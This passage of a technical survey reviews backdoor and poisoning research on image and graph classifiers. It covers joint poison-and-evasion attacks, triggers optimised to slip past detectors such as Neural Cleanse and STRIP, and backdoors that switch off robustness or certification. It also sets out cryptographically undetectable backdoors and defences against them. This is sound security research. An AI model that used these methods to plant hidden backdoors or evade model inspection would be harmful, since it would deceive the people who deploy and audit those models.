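Pang and colleagues plot the effect for $d = 50$, which makes the exponent 25.5. Applying a tenth of the full perturbation to the image then leaves $0.9^{25.5} \approx 0.07$ of the side effects, a reduction of roughly 93%. They also prove, without assuming a low cap, that the proportional reduction in side effects is always larger than the proportional change to the image.

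As in the threshold classifier example, the image and the boundary move towards each other, but here moving the boundary gets steeply harder with distance. The last part of the bulge is by far the hardest to produce, so the attacker does better to cover that distance by moving the image.

The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but overestimates its size. For traffic signs, it predicts that 5% of the full image change should remove 73% of the side effects, but the measured figure was 48%. The mismatch is much larger on CIFAR-10, where an attacker who accepts 10% of the side effects should need less than 9% of the full image change but needed 63%. Using 50 dimensions already favours the model, since using all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would make the formula predict that nearly all the side effects vanish after a tiny change. One likely reason for the mismatch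 is that real photographs occupy a very small part of the space of possible pixel values, so they don't fill the cap evenly in every direction. The boundaries of real networks also needn't be flat or spherical.

### Getting past detectors and retraining

An attacker who can split an attack between the image and the model can also spread the evidence across both. Pang and colleagues ran three detectors on their attacks. One compares the image with a reconstruction that resembles clean images, one uses randomised smoothing, and one measures curvature, meaning how abruptly the loss changes around the input. High curvature may be a sign that someone has altered the decision boundary there.

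On the ImageNet subset, as the image change rose from 0 to 0.35 of its full size, the detection rate rose from 17% to 53% for reconstruction and from 16% to 47% for smoothing, but fell from 63% to 44% for curvature. On CIFAR-10, with an image change of 0.23, the rates were 29% for reconstruction, 43% for smoothing and 29% for curvature. The attacker had not designed the attack to evade any of these detectors, so they would probably detect a better-informed attacker less often.

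Curvature may be an especially weak signal for this kind of poison. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) uses kernel regression, a simpler model that is easier to analyse mathematically, to study attacks that add many copies of one mislabelled example. It finds conditions under which the copies work very well and leave the curvature low. Pang and colleagues also alter their models by retraining on repeated copies of one mislabelled image, although the kernel regression result may not carry over to a ResNet.

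Adversarial retraining, meant to clean the poisoned models through adversarial training that starts from their poisoned weights, made them much harder to fool with PGD but often did not stop the joint attack. On skin images, PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time after retraining, while the joint attack succeeded close to 80% of the time.

The joint attack did this with a smaller image change. The text of the paper puts the difference for skin images at two orders of magnitude, but the limits that the paper lists differ by a factor of 30:

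| Images | Largest change, PGD | Largest change, joint attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 15 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 |
| Skin lesions | 0.03 | 0.001 | 30 |
| Traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

On traffic signs the joint attack had no advantage in size at all.

The smallest limits on pixel changes are also odd. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper's other settings imply, one brightness level is about 0.004. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round it away. So the result on skin images looks close to poisoning alone. Adversarial retraining teaches a model to give consistent answers near the defender's own training examples, and there is no strong reason to expect it to correct a wrong answer the model has learned for one other image.

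### Backdoors whose trigger and model fit each other

The same alternation can improve an ordinary backdoor, and here Pang and colleagues do compare planned and unplanned versions. They start from an existing attack called TrojanNN, in which the attacker fixes the trigger's shape, adjusts its pixels to excite neurons that clean images seldom activate, and then retrains the model to respond to the trigger. Retraining can shift those neurons, so the trigger may no longer fit the finished model well.

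In the improved version, the attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger to the current model and adjusting the model to the current trigger. On traffic signs, with a trigger 0.4 times as wide as the image and a transparency of 0.7, the success rate was 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN's. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller and less transparent trigger, the difference was 36 points. Some of these gains may come from the new objective, which targets misclassification directly rather than the activity of selected neurons, but the comparison is still better evidence for the value of planning than the amplification experiment.

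A trigger's size trades off against its transparency, much as image change trades off against side effects. A slightly more opaque trigger can be considerably smaller and still succeed as often.

The attacker can also build a detector's test into the objective. Neural Cleanse looks for classes that a small patch can reach, so Pang and colleagues made the size of the trigger's mask one of the costs. STRIP looks for predictions that stay the same when it blends images, so they rewarded the model for varied predictions on such blends. With a trigger 0.4 times the image width on traffic signs, the new attack's Neural Cleanse score differed from TrojanNN's by more than 2, which is as large as the usual alarm threshold. STRIP's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was worse by more than 0.3. A third detector, ABS, stimulates individual neurons and checks for abnormal jumps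 in the output. On CIFAR-10 it detected TrojanNN almost every time, but its detection rate on the new attack fell to 40% for large triggers. The attacker needs to know how these detectors work, but all three are public.

Since each detector examines one side of the attack, Pang and colleagues combined two. Their ensemble runs Neural Cleanse on the model to reconstruct a likely trigger and pastes that trigger onto a clean image. It then blends this image with the incoming one in different proportions and measures how much the entropy of the predictions varies. If the incoming image carries a trigger, every blend contains two triggers and one of them always dominates, so the entropy stays steady. If the incoming image is clean, the pasted trigger dominates only in some proportions, so the entropy varies more.

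The ensemble beat STRIP alone against the improved backdoor, but by less than 0.2 in F1 score, and it helped least with small triggers. Against the original TrojanNN it did worse than STRIP alone. It also relies on Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger, and a poor reconstruction undermines every later step. The attacker in this test had optimised against the two detectors separately, not against the ensemble, so the gain might not survive an adaptive attack.

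More recent backdoor papers use joint optimisation as a standard tool. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) attack vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. They noticed that a trigger trained in one patch also works in neighbouring patches, though less so when the trigger is faint. To make a faint trigger work everywhere, they vary its position during training and optimise it together with the model. The trigger succeeded 99.13% of the time on average across all patch positions.

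Liu and colleagues' objection to separate optimisation is similar to the complaint about TrojanNN. The trigger and the weights appear in the same term of the loss, so changing one changes what is best for the other. If the attacker finishes optimising one before starting on the other, the search can get stuck in a poor combination. They therefore switch between the two after only a few steps, so that each can adapt to small changes in the other.

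*Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) describes an attack hidden in an add-on for vision models. The attacker optimises the parameters of a small module together with the trigger, then publishes the module, which supposedly improves a model's accuracy on new tasks. A developer who installs it may end up with a backdoor even after checking the main model carefully.

In both of these attacks, the attacker finishes the trigger before anyone uses the model. The *PASTA* attacker can choose where to put the trigger, but doesn't search for a new perturbation on every image. AdvTrojan, which the next section covers, combines a planted trigger with a perturbation computed at inference.

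### One budget for a graph

Erdogan and colleagues made the comparison that the amplification experiment lacks. They used graph networks, which label each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. The attacker has the shared budget described earlier, 5% of the edges, and the combined attack splits it equally between training and inference.

An edge is either there or not, so the attacker has no gradient to follow directly. The search method, PR-BCD, gives possible edges a probability of being flipped and adjusts the probabilities by gradient steps. The largest graph tested, PubMed, has 19,717 nodes and so nearly 200 million possible edges, so the search works on a random block of edges at a time, keeping the promising ones and replacing the rest with new candidates. After each step, it adjusts the probabilities to keep the expected number of flips within budget. At the end,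 it samples several graphs from the probabilities and keeps the most damaging one. For poisoning, the attacker must also trace how each flip affects the model through a simulated training run, much as in *MetaPoison*.

Erdogan and colleagues built two versions of the combined attack. In the sequential version, the attacker poisons the graph without considering the later evasion attack, lets the victim train, and then runs evasion on the trained model. In the nested version, the attacker runs a trial evasion attack inside every poisoning step and scores each candidate poison by the model's accuracy after that evasion. The nested attacker looks for poison that makes the model vulnerable to evasion as well as inaccurate.

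The table gives some of the measured accuracies, in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The combined column shows the better of the two versions. GCN, GAT, APPNP and RGCN are types of graph network, and RGCN is designed to resist attacks. "New nodes" means that the test nodes joined the graph only after training.

| Network and graph | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
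| GCN, PubMed | 78 | 41 | 12 | 3 |
| RGCN, PubMed | 77 | 43 | 42 | 15 |
| GCN, Cora, new nodes | 75 | 42 | 68 | 30 |
| APPNP, Cora, new nodes | 82 | 53 | 78 | 37 |
| GAT, Cora | 69 | 22 | 48 | 29 |
| RGCN, CiteSeer | 63 | 39 | 59 | 47 |

The most dramatic result is in the first row, where accuracy on PubMed fell to 3%. Random guessing would get about a third of the nodes right, since PubMed has three classes. But poisoning alone had already brought accuracy down to 12%. The training set has only 60 labelled nodes, 20 per class, and a fairly small number of edge changes can cut them off from the rest of the graph. Evasion is harder on a large graph because the attacker must spread the changes over many test nodes. In the experiments, evasion weakened markedly as the test set grew, while poisoning and the combined attack on PubMed weakened much less.

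The rows with new nodes are stronger evidence that poisoning and evasion reinforce each other. On Cora with APPNP, using the whole budget for poisoning lowered accuracy by 4 points, and using it all for evasion lowered it by 29. Splitting the budget equally lowered it by 45, more than the two full-budget attacks added together. The same is true in five of the eight experiments with new nodes. In the threshold classifier, splitting a shared budget gained almost nothing, so poison must affect these networks in some way that adding two shifts doesn't capture. Poison that barely affects accuracy could still be shrinking the margins of many nodes at once.

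The combined attack may suit graphs because the poisoned edges stay in the graph after training, and the evasion changes are added to them. An edge that the attacker added for training can therefore do further damage at inference without another change, whereas a poisoned photograph is no longer used once training is over.

### When splitting the budget loses

The GAT row is the case from the previous section in which evasion alone beat the split attack. Such cases aren't rare. Across the 35 combinations of network, graph and setting that Erdogan and colleagues report, the combined attack always beat poisoning, but evasion alone beat the combined attack in 11 and tied with it in one. None of the 11 was on PubMed.

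The best possible joint attack can't do worse than evasion alone, but the one tested had to split its budget equally between poisoning and evasion. An equal split helps only if poisoning with half the budget does more harm than using that half for further evasion. Against GAT on Cora, poisoning was much weaker than evasion, leaving 48% accuracy even with the full budget, so the equal split moved half the budget to the less effective attack.

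The more effective stage to attack also varies from graph to graph. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still tests evasion and poisoning separately, at equal budgets. With a budget of one change, the Nettack attack succeeded 27% of the time in evasion and 33% in poisoning on Cora, and 26% and 35% on CiteSeer, another citation graph. On PubMed, evasion was slightly ahead, at 31% against 30%. Dividing the budget between the two stages in a way that suits one graph may well be wrong for another.

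Weak search is the other reason. The sequential attack is the nested attack with no steps of trial evasion, so a perfect nested search could never do worse than the sequential attack at the same split. Against GAT on CiteSeer, however, accuracy was 38% after the nested attack and 30% after the sequential one. The gap is larger than the reported standard errors would explain, so the nested search missed attacks that a simpler procedure found.

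Several approximations could be responsible. The search optimises probabilities and then has to convert them into actual edges. It processes only one block of the graph at a time, and small blocks made all the attacks weaker. The attacker also has to guess, while still poisoning, which evasion changes will work on a model that hasn't been trained yet. Erdogan and colleagues expected a longer trial evasion to help with this, but the number of steps made no significant difference.

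*EvA* (2025) replaces gradient-based search with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate attacks and recombines the best. At a budget of 10% of the edges, it found more damaging changes than PR-BCD. Both methods used most of their budget on nodes with few neighbours, but EvA used more of it than PR-BCD did on well-connected nodes and on nodes the model classified with a wide margin. PR-BCD therefore seems to favour easier targets. Erdogan and colleagues used PR-BCD for every attack, so a better search might change which column ranks first.

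### How much the planning adds

With the split fixed, the sequential and nested attacks differ only in whether the poisoner anticipates the evasion. Erdogan and colleagues compared the two in 27 cases. The nested attack left lower accuracy in 15, the sequential attack in 7, and they tied in 5, though many of the differences were within one standard error. The nested attack's clearest advantage was against RGCN on PubMed, where accuracy was 15%, compared with 28% after the sequential attack.

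On this evidence, most of the extra damage to graph networks comes from access to both stages, and planning adds a little. Stronger search methods might increase planning's share. Planning seems to matter more for triggers in images, judging by the gap between TrojanNN and its improved version. A trigger has to match what the model has learned, whereas an attacker can fit an evasion attack to any model.

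Duddu and colleagues define collusion between attackers as explicit coordination, and suggest that it could happen through a market where one party sells the results of an attack to another. A sequential attack on a graph needs very little coordination. If someone has already poisoned a public graph to lower a model's accuracy, a second attacker can run evasion on the trained model without contacting the first. The image attack of Pang and colleagues needs more coordination, because the poisoner has to know exactly which picture the evader will submit.

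Duddu and colleagues also offer a rule for predicting which attacks help each other. Poisoning adds unusual examples, which lengthens the tail of rare cases in the training data. Models handle rare cases badly, so evasion gets easier on them. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic based on correlations. It does not account for the attacker's choice of perturbation, which is central to the spherical-cap argument, so both explanations could be partly right.

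Their rule also predicts that poisoning can hinder model extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The rule implies that a longer tail makes copying harder. To test this, Duddu and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by a small white square, then trained copies using up to 25,000 queries. With 5% of the training data poisoned, agreement between copy and original fell from 90% to 84% on CIFAR-10, and from 67% to 40% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

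This could matter for evasion, because attackers who can't see a model's weights often run PGD on a copy. Poison that makes the copy worse might protect the original. Duddu and colleagues didn't test this, and their backdoor did unusual damage to the original model, cutting its accuracy from 87% to 78% on CIFAR-10 and from 62% to 34% on CIFAR-100. Any customer would notice drops that large. Damaged models may be harder to copy, in which case a backdoor that preserves clean accuracy would give no such protection.

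## Backdoors that switch off a model's robustness

An attacker can use poisoning to weaken a model's resistance to evasion without teaching it wrong answers. Small perturbations then work again on a model trained to withstand them. Accuracy tests on clean inputs don't measure that resistance, and robustness tests measure it only on the kinds of input the tester thinks to try.

### A trigger that undoes adversarial training

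*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvTrojan, an attack of this kind. Without the trigger, an infected model withstands PGD about as well as a clean model that was adversarially trained. With the trigger, a small white patch near one corner of the image, the model still classifies the image correctly, but a small perturbation is enough to fool it, as it would be for an undefended model.

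The attacker needs both the trigger and a perturbation. The trigger only makes the model easy to attack, rather than forcing a particular answer as in an ordinary backdoor, and the attacker then computes a new perturbation for each image. The table gives the infected models' accuracy in per cent. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Images | Clean | Perturbed | Trigger and perturbation |
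|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.07 | 90.79 | 1.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.13 | 69.80 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.29 | 39.82 | 0.27 |

Liu and colleagues also pasted the patch at a random place on the images in the middle column, so that column doesn't quite show evasion alone. Both sets of attacked images contain a patch and a perturbation, and the attack works fully only when the patch is in the right place. They also report that the trigger without a perturbation left accuracy unchanged.

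On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone does not lower accuracy, the perturbation alone lowers it by 49 percentage points, and the two together lower it by 89. The threshold classifier showed the same pattern, since poisoning could reduce an input's margin without causing an error. But adversarial training is far from a complete defence on CIFAR-10, where evasion succeeds on 60% of the images even without a backdoor. The backdoor makes more difference on MNIST, where it raises the failure rate from 9% to 99%.

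According to Liu and colleagues, adversarial training makes a model rely on robust features, and the trigger switches off robustness by making the model use non-robust features again. Non-robust features are patterns that help a model to classify images but that a small perturbation can alter. To support this explanation, they gradually brightened the trigger and measured how the models' internal features changed. The features hardly changed in models without the backdoor, but in the infected CIFAR-10 model they shifted sharply once the trigger passed about 80% of its full brightness.

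The attacker needs little access to the model at inference, because the triggered model behaves like an undefended one, and perturbations computed on a separately trained undefended model usually work on it too. Perturbations made this way cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.37%. Forcing a specific wrong label is harder, and succeeded 52% to 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the label, and 10% to 72% of the time on MNIST.

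### Detectors and shared training

Neural Cleanse and STRIP both look for a trigger that forces one answer, but AdvTrojan's patch does not force one. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged no class and missed every attacked image. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it flagged one class out of ten and missed 84% and 88% of the attacked images. STRIP, set to reject 2% of clean inputs, missed 80% of the attacked images on MNIST, 93% on Fashion-MNIST and all of them on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues' ensemble of the two detectors missed every attacked image on all three datasets.

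Liu and colleagues also wrote an adaptive version of Neural Cleanse that searches for a patch that leaves accuracy intact but makes the model vulnerable to perturbation. This version found no suspicious class. They attribute this to the size of the search, since each candidate patch needs its own evasion attack. But their version looks for a patch that makes it easy to perturb inputs into one class, and the backdoor has no fixed target class. A search for any patch that lowers robust accuracy might work better.

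To test randomised smoothing, they classified each attacked image 100 times under random noise and kept the predictions with a certified $\ell_2$ radius above 0.4. On CIFAR-10 only 0.39% of those predictions were correct, and on the other two datasets none were. The certificates were valid, but they applied to images the attacker had already altered. The test was also demanding, because a change of 8 brightness levels to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale, which a radius of 0.4 would not cover even on a model without a backdoor.

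The attack also worked in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending updates computed on their own data. One malicious participant joined ten honest ones. On CIFAR-10 the shared model reached about 65% accuracy on clean images and on images with only the trigger, a little over 40% on perturbed images, and about 12% on images with both the trigger and a perturbation. The results were similar when the server used Krum, a rule for combining updates that is meant to resist malicious participants. However, 65% is well below the centrally trained model's 89%, so a project with a target accuracy might reject such a model.

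The evidence comes mostly from small images. Liu and colleagues tried one dataset of larger images, Caltech-101, and the infected model classified only 40.73% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 12.30% under evasion and zero with the trigger added. Few people would deploy that model, and it had little robustness for a trigger to remove. These results don't show whether AdvTrojan can hide in an accurate model of high-resolution images.

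### Making the certifier give up

An attacker can prevent a certifier from finding a proof of robustness, even though a valid proof, unlike a robustness score from a search, can't be falsified. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz studied this attack in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021), three years before they published *FullCert*.

One backdoor attack targets systems that run a certifier on every live input. If the certifier can prove that no small perturbation would change the model's prediction, the system uses that prediction. Otherwise the model abstains and a fallback takes over, such as a human reviewer or a simpler program. The backdoor leaves accuracy and certification intact on clean inputs but makes certification fail when the trigger appears.

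An attacker who controls training can build this behaviour into the training objective. An attacker who can only add data has to use examples that give the model no consistent answer for triggered images, which leaves its predictions too uncertain to certify. The table shows the percentage of MNIST predictions that the certifier could prove stable after the model was trained with poisoned examples amounting to 1% of the clean data. Provable training adjusts the network so that the certifier's bounds are tight. The radii are $\ell_\infty$ limits on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 5 and 13 brightness levels.

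| Training method | Clean, radius 0.02 | Triggered, radius 0.02 | Clean, radius 0.05 | Triggered, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6 | 15.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 91.5 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Provable | 97.2 | 33.8 | 94.8 | 93.6 |

The last row shows that the trigger hardly reduced the number of certificates for provable training at the larger radius, but these certificates cover wrong answers as well as right ones. Averaged over the five radii tested, the provably trained models classified only 8.8% of triggered images correctly, about what guessing would achieve with ten digits. So at radius 0.05 the models were probably certifying wrong answers as stable, which is worse than abstaining. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards stable predictions so strongly that the network settles on an arbitrary label when the data gives it no consistent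 one.

An attacker who controls training can also keep the model's answers correct. In this version of the attack, the model classified 98.6% of triggered digits correctly, but the certifier could verify only 7.8% of its predictions on them at radius 0.03, compared with 95.7% on clean images.

The harm from these abstentions depends on the fallback that handles them. If the model costs $c_m$ per input and the fallback costs $c_f$, and the model abstains on a share $a$ of inputs, the average cost per input is $c_m + a\,c_f$. Under provable training at radius 0.02, the model abstained on 2.8% of clean images and 66.2% of triggered ones. If a person reviews each uncertified input, an attacker who puts the trigger on every input makes the review queue about 24 times as long. One of the paper's examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware, where a trigger hidden in a popular code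 library could overwhelm the human reviewers.

Some teams run the certifier only on a test set before release. They would have a score of 97% on clean images and no warning that the score didn't apply to triggered ones. But inputs without a certificate may still be safe, and Lorenz and colleagues did not measure how often evasion succeeds once the trigger is present.

The effect was smaller on more realistic models. On German traffic signs, with provable training and a radius of 0.005, the share of images certified as robust fell from 82% for clean images to 41% for triggered ones. On a larger network with adversarial training, it fell from 20% to 10%; the starting point was low because these certifiers work poorly on large networks. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor, as expected, because the backdoor has no target class. Removing the 75% of neurons in one layer that were least active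 on clean data, then retraining briefly, raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean ones.

### Poison that shrinks certified radii

Poisoning can also weaken certificates without a trigger. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) poisoned training data to shrink the radius that randomised smoothing certifies. They changed training images of one class by at most about 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and about 25 on MNIST, and kept the labels correct. They chose the changes to minimise that class's average certified radius, counting misclassified images as radius zero.

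The attacker has to optimise the poison against a robust training method, because existing poison designed for ordinary training is much less effective against one. On CIFAR-10, such poison lowered accuracy on its target class from 93% to 0.4% under ordinary training, but accuracy stayed at 88% when the victim trained with Gaussian noise, the usual preparation for smoothing.

The table gives results for the CIFAR-10 class "ship", with noise of standard deviation 0.25. MACER maximises the certified radius directly, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed model.

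| Training method | Average radius, clean | Average radius, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% | 27% |
| MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% | 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% | 56% |

A classifier with one threshold, as in the earlier example, shows why the attack works. Suppose the attacker moves the training points of one class away from the other class. The threshold then moves in the same direction. The test points of that class haven't moved, so they are now closer to the threshold. Their certified radius is the distance to the threshold in this case, so it shrinks. Mehra and colleagues prove that for small changes this is the attacker's best strategy in one dimension.

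The same thing seems to happen in neural networks, and it makes a later evasion attack easier. Mehra and colleagues ran PGD against the smoothed CIFAR-10 model trained with Gaussian noise, and measured the average $\ell_2$ length of the perturbations needed to fool it on clean test images of ships. Poisoning reduced this average from 1.75 to 0.13, a factor of 13. An evasion attacker who had nothing to do with the poisoning would benefit just as much.

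The attack is easier to notice than AdvTrojan, because the damage shows on clean test images. Under Gaussian training, accuracy in one class of ten fell by 59 percentage points. That lowers overall accuracy by about 6 points if the other classes are unaffected, and anyone who checks each class separately would see the fall at once. The damage under MACER would be harder to notice, since the average radius shrank by 36% while accuracy in the class fell by only 11 points, and a developer who has never trained on clean data has no normal radius for comparison. Mehra and colleagues tested only MNIST and CIFAR-10, because optimising the poison for a collection as large as ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

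### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings a model can contain a backdoor that no practical detector can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

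They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The result depends on what the inspector can see.

The theorem covers every training procedure when the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nearly all modern cryptography makes the same assumption. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature check into the model alongside the normal classifier, and the check changes the answer if part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. Nobody without the key can find such an input, even after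 seeing many others.

An inspector who can read the weights may notice the signature check. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), which tried the method on image classifiers, likewise notes that inspectors must be limited to querying the model, and that the check adds considerable computation.

A separate theorem covers inspectors who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer of random Fourier features:

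$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The training procedure draws the vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random and fits only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest company draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign, so the sum and the decision reverse too. The backdoor is undetectable if certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, an assumption that also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The company can use the agreed data and training code, because it tampers only with the random numbers.

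This limits what anyone can learn by testing a finished model. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. The backdoored version has an adversarial example near every input, but every efficient test, including PGD with more restarts, gives almost the same results on both versions, because a test that could tell them apart would detect the backdoor.

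The same argument applies to certifiers. A sound certifier can't certify the backdoored model at a radius that includes the attacker's perturbation. If the certifier is also efficient, it can't distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one, so it must nearly always fail on the honest model too, even though that model is robust. Therefore, if a sound and efficient certifier succeeds on most inputs to models from some training method, that method can't have an undetectable backdoor that works on most inputs within the certified radius. This doesn't rule out a backdoor triggered by a visible sticker, which usually lies outside that radius.

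### How close the theorems come to deployed models

The random-feature construction has a weakness that its inventors did not analyse. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The key therefore gives its owner no advantage, even though the backdoor is undetectable.

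Their own construction does give the owner an advantage, and even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the two kinds of model. It works in deep networks if the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. But the key produces adversarial examples in which a large change to the input barely changes the output. These could let an attacker pass off one thing as another, but they aren't the small, damaging perturbations used in evasion attacks.

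Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hide a faint pattern in the final layers of pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers, and cover it with random noise. These classifiers are closer to the models people download. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible at the relevant settings. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 over random guessing.

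The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the clean model, and under the proof's conditions the copy should give the same answers as the clean model. In the experiments, though, the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. A buyer who knew the clean model's accuracy could test for a backdoor by looking for a drop at the upper end of that range, so the theorem may describe networks of this size only loosely.

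All these constructions require control over the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only supply mislabelled examples can't get the same protection. If training on labelled examples is a practical way to teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs as the attacker used can repeat the training and obtain a working copy of the trigger rule.

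The defender must still get those examples, perhaps by investigating a past attack, and Kaneko treats this as a separate problem. The theorem also doesn't cover training images that the attacker has optimised, such as those of Mehra and colleagues. Even with these gaps, it suggests that the danger of cryptographic backdoors comes mainly from dishonest contractors and model publishers, and much less from people who slip mislabelled data into a public dataset.

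### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to remove one. The obvious method is to train the model a little further, but Choudhary and colleagues found that this weakened their backdoor in some cases and not in others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. An attacker could use this to preserve a backdoor, although a customer would probably notice that the weights weren't changing.

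They also analysed smoothing, which protects against perturbations well below the noise level. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger perturbation. More noise protects against larger perturbations but makes the model less accurate.

According to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the underlying problem is that smoothing queries the model only near the input in question. An attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing average accuracy. The paper's method instead queries the model at random points elsewhere and works out the answer from the results.

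The idea comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and has it add the two results. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer therefore almost always gives the correct sum, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

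Suppose a model predicts a number whose true value is a linear function of the input. To get a prediction for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to $x^*$. The defender chooses the pair so that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on average will usually be right at both, whatever the attacker has planted at $x^*$. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median.

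The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the customer can check on a small labelled sample. It also requires the true relationship to be simple, and the customer generally has to assume this. The proofs cover relationships close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, with inputs spread evenly over a known region. For yes-or-no inputs, they also cover some functions such as shallow decision trees, and there the method produces a complete clean model.

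Precision is another obstacle, because in the basic linear method, small errors at the two random points grow as the defender extends the line. Guaranteeing a final error below $\delta$ with $n$ input values requires a model that is within $\delta/20n$ of the truth on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the model would have to be about 61,000 times as precise as the final answer. A better version reduces this loss of precision when the noise in the true labels is harmless, but the loss grows very quickly for polynomials of higher degree.

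The method doesn't yet apply to the image classifiers that AdvTrojan and the certifier attacks target, because photographs don't fill a known region evenly and nobody has a simple formula for whether one shows a ship. The 2024 paper calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. The method is closer to practical use for a model that predicts a number from a few well-understood measurements. But a customer with such a model may also be able to fit a simple one from scratch, so the method is only worth using when it takes fewer resources than that.

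## How a defence against one attack changes exposure to the other

Adversarially training a model to resist evasion also changes what it learns from poisoned data. Depending on the kind of poison, this either makes the model much easier to backdoor or leaves the poison with almost no effect.

### Stronger backdoors in robust models

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained networks on poisoned data, some normally and others adversarially with PGD. They poisoned 5% of the training images by adding a small sticker to the bottom-right corner. These images all came from one target class and kept their correct labels. The attacker hopes the model will learn to associate the sticker with that class. Stronger clean-label attacks use another model to make the trigger easier to learn, but Weng and colleagues omitted this step because it might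 have interfered with the adversarial training.

| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

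On ImageNet, poison that hardly affected a normally trained model worked on about two-thirds of triggered images after adversarial training. Adversarial training also made weaker poison more effective, raising backdoor success from 31% to 70% when the sticker was a single pixel on CIFAR-10, and from 15% to 89% when only 1% of the images carried the full sticker. None of these tests combined the sticker with a PGD attack.

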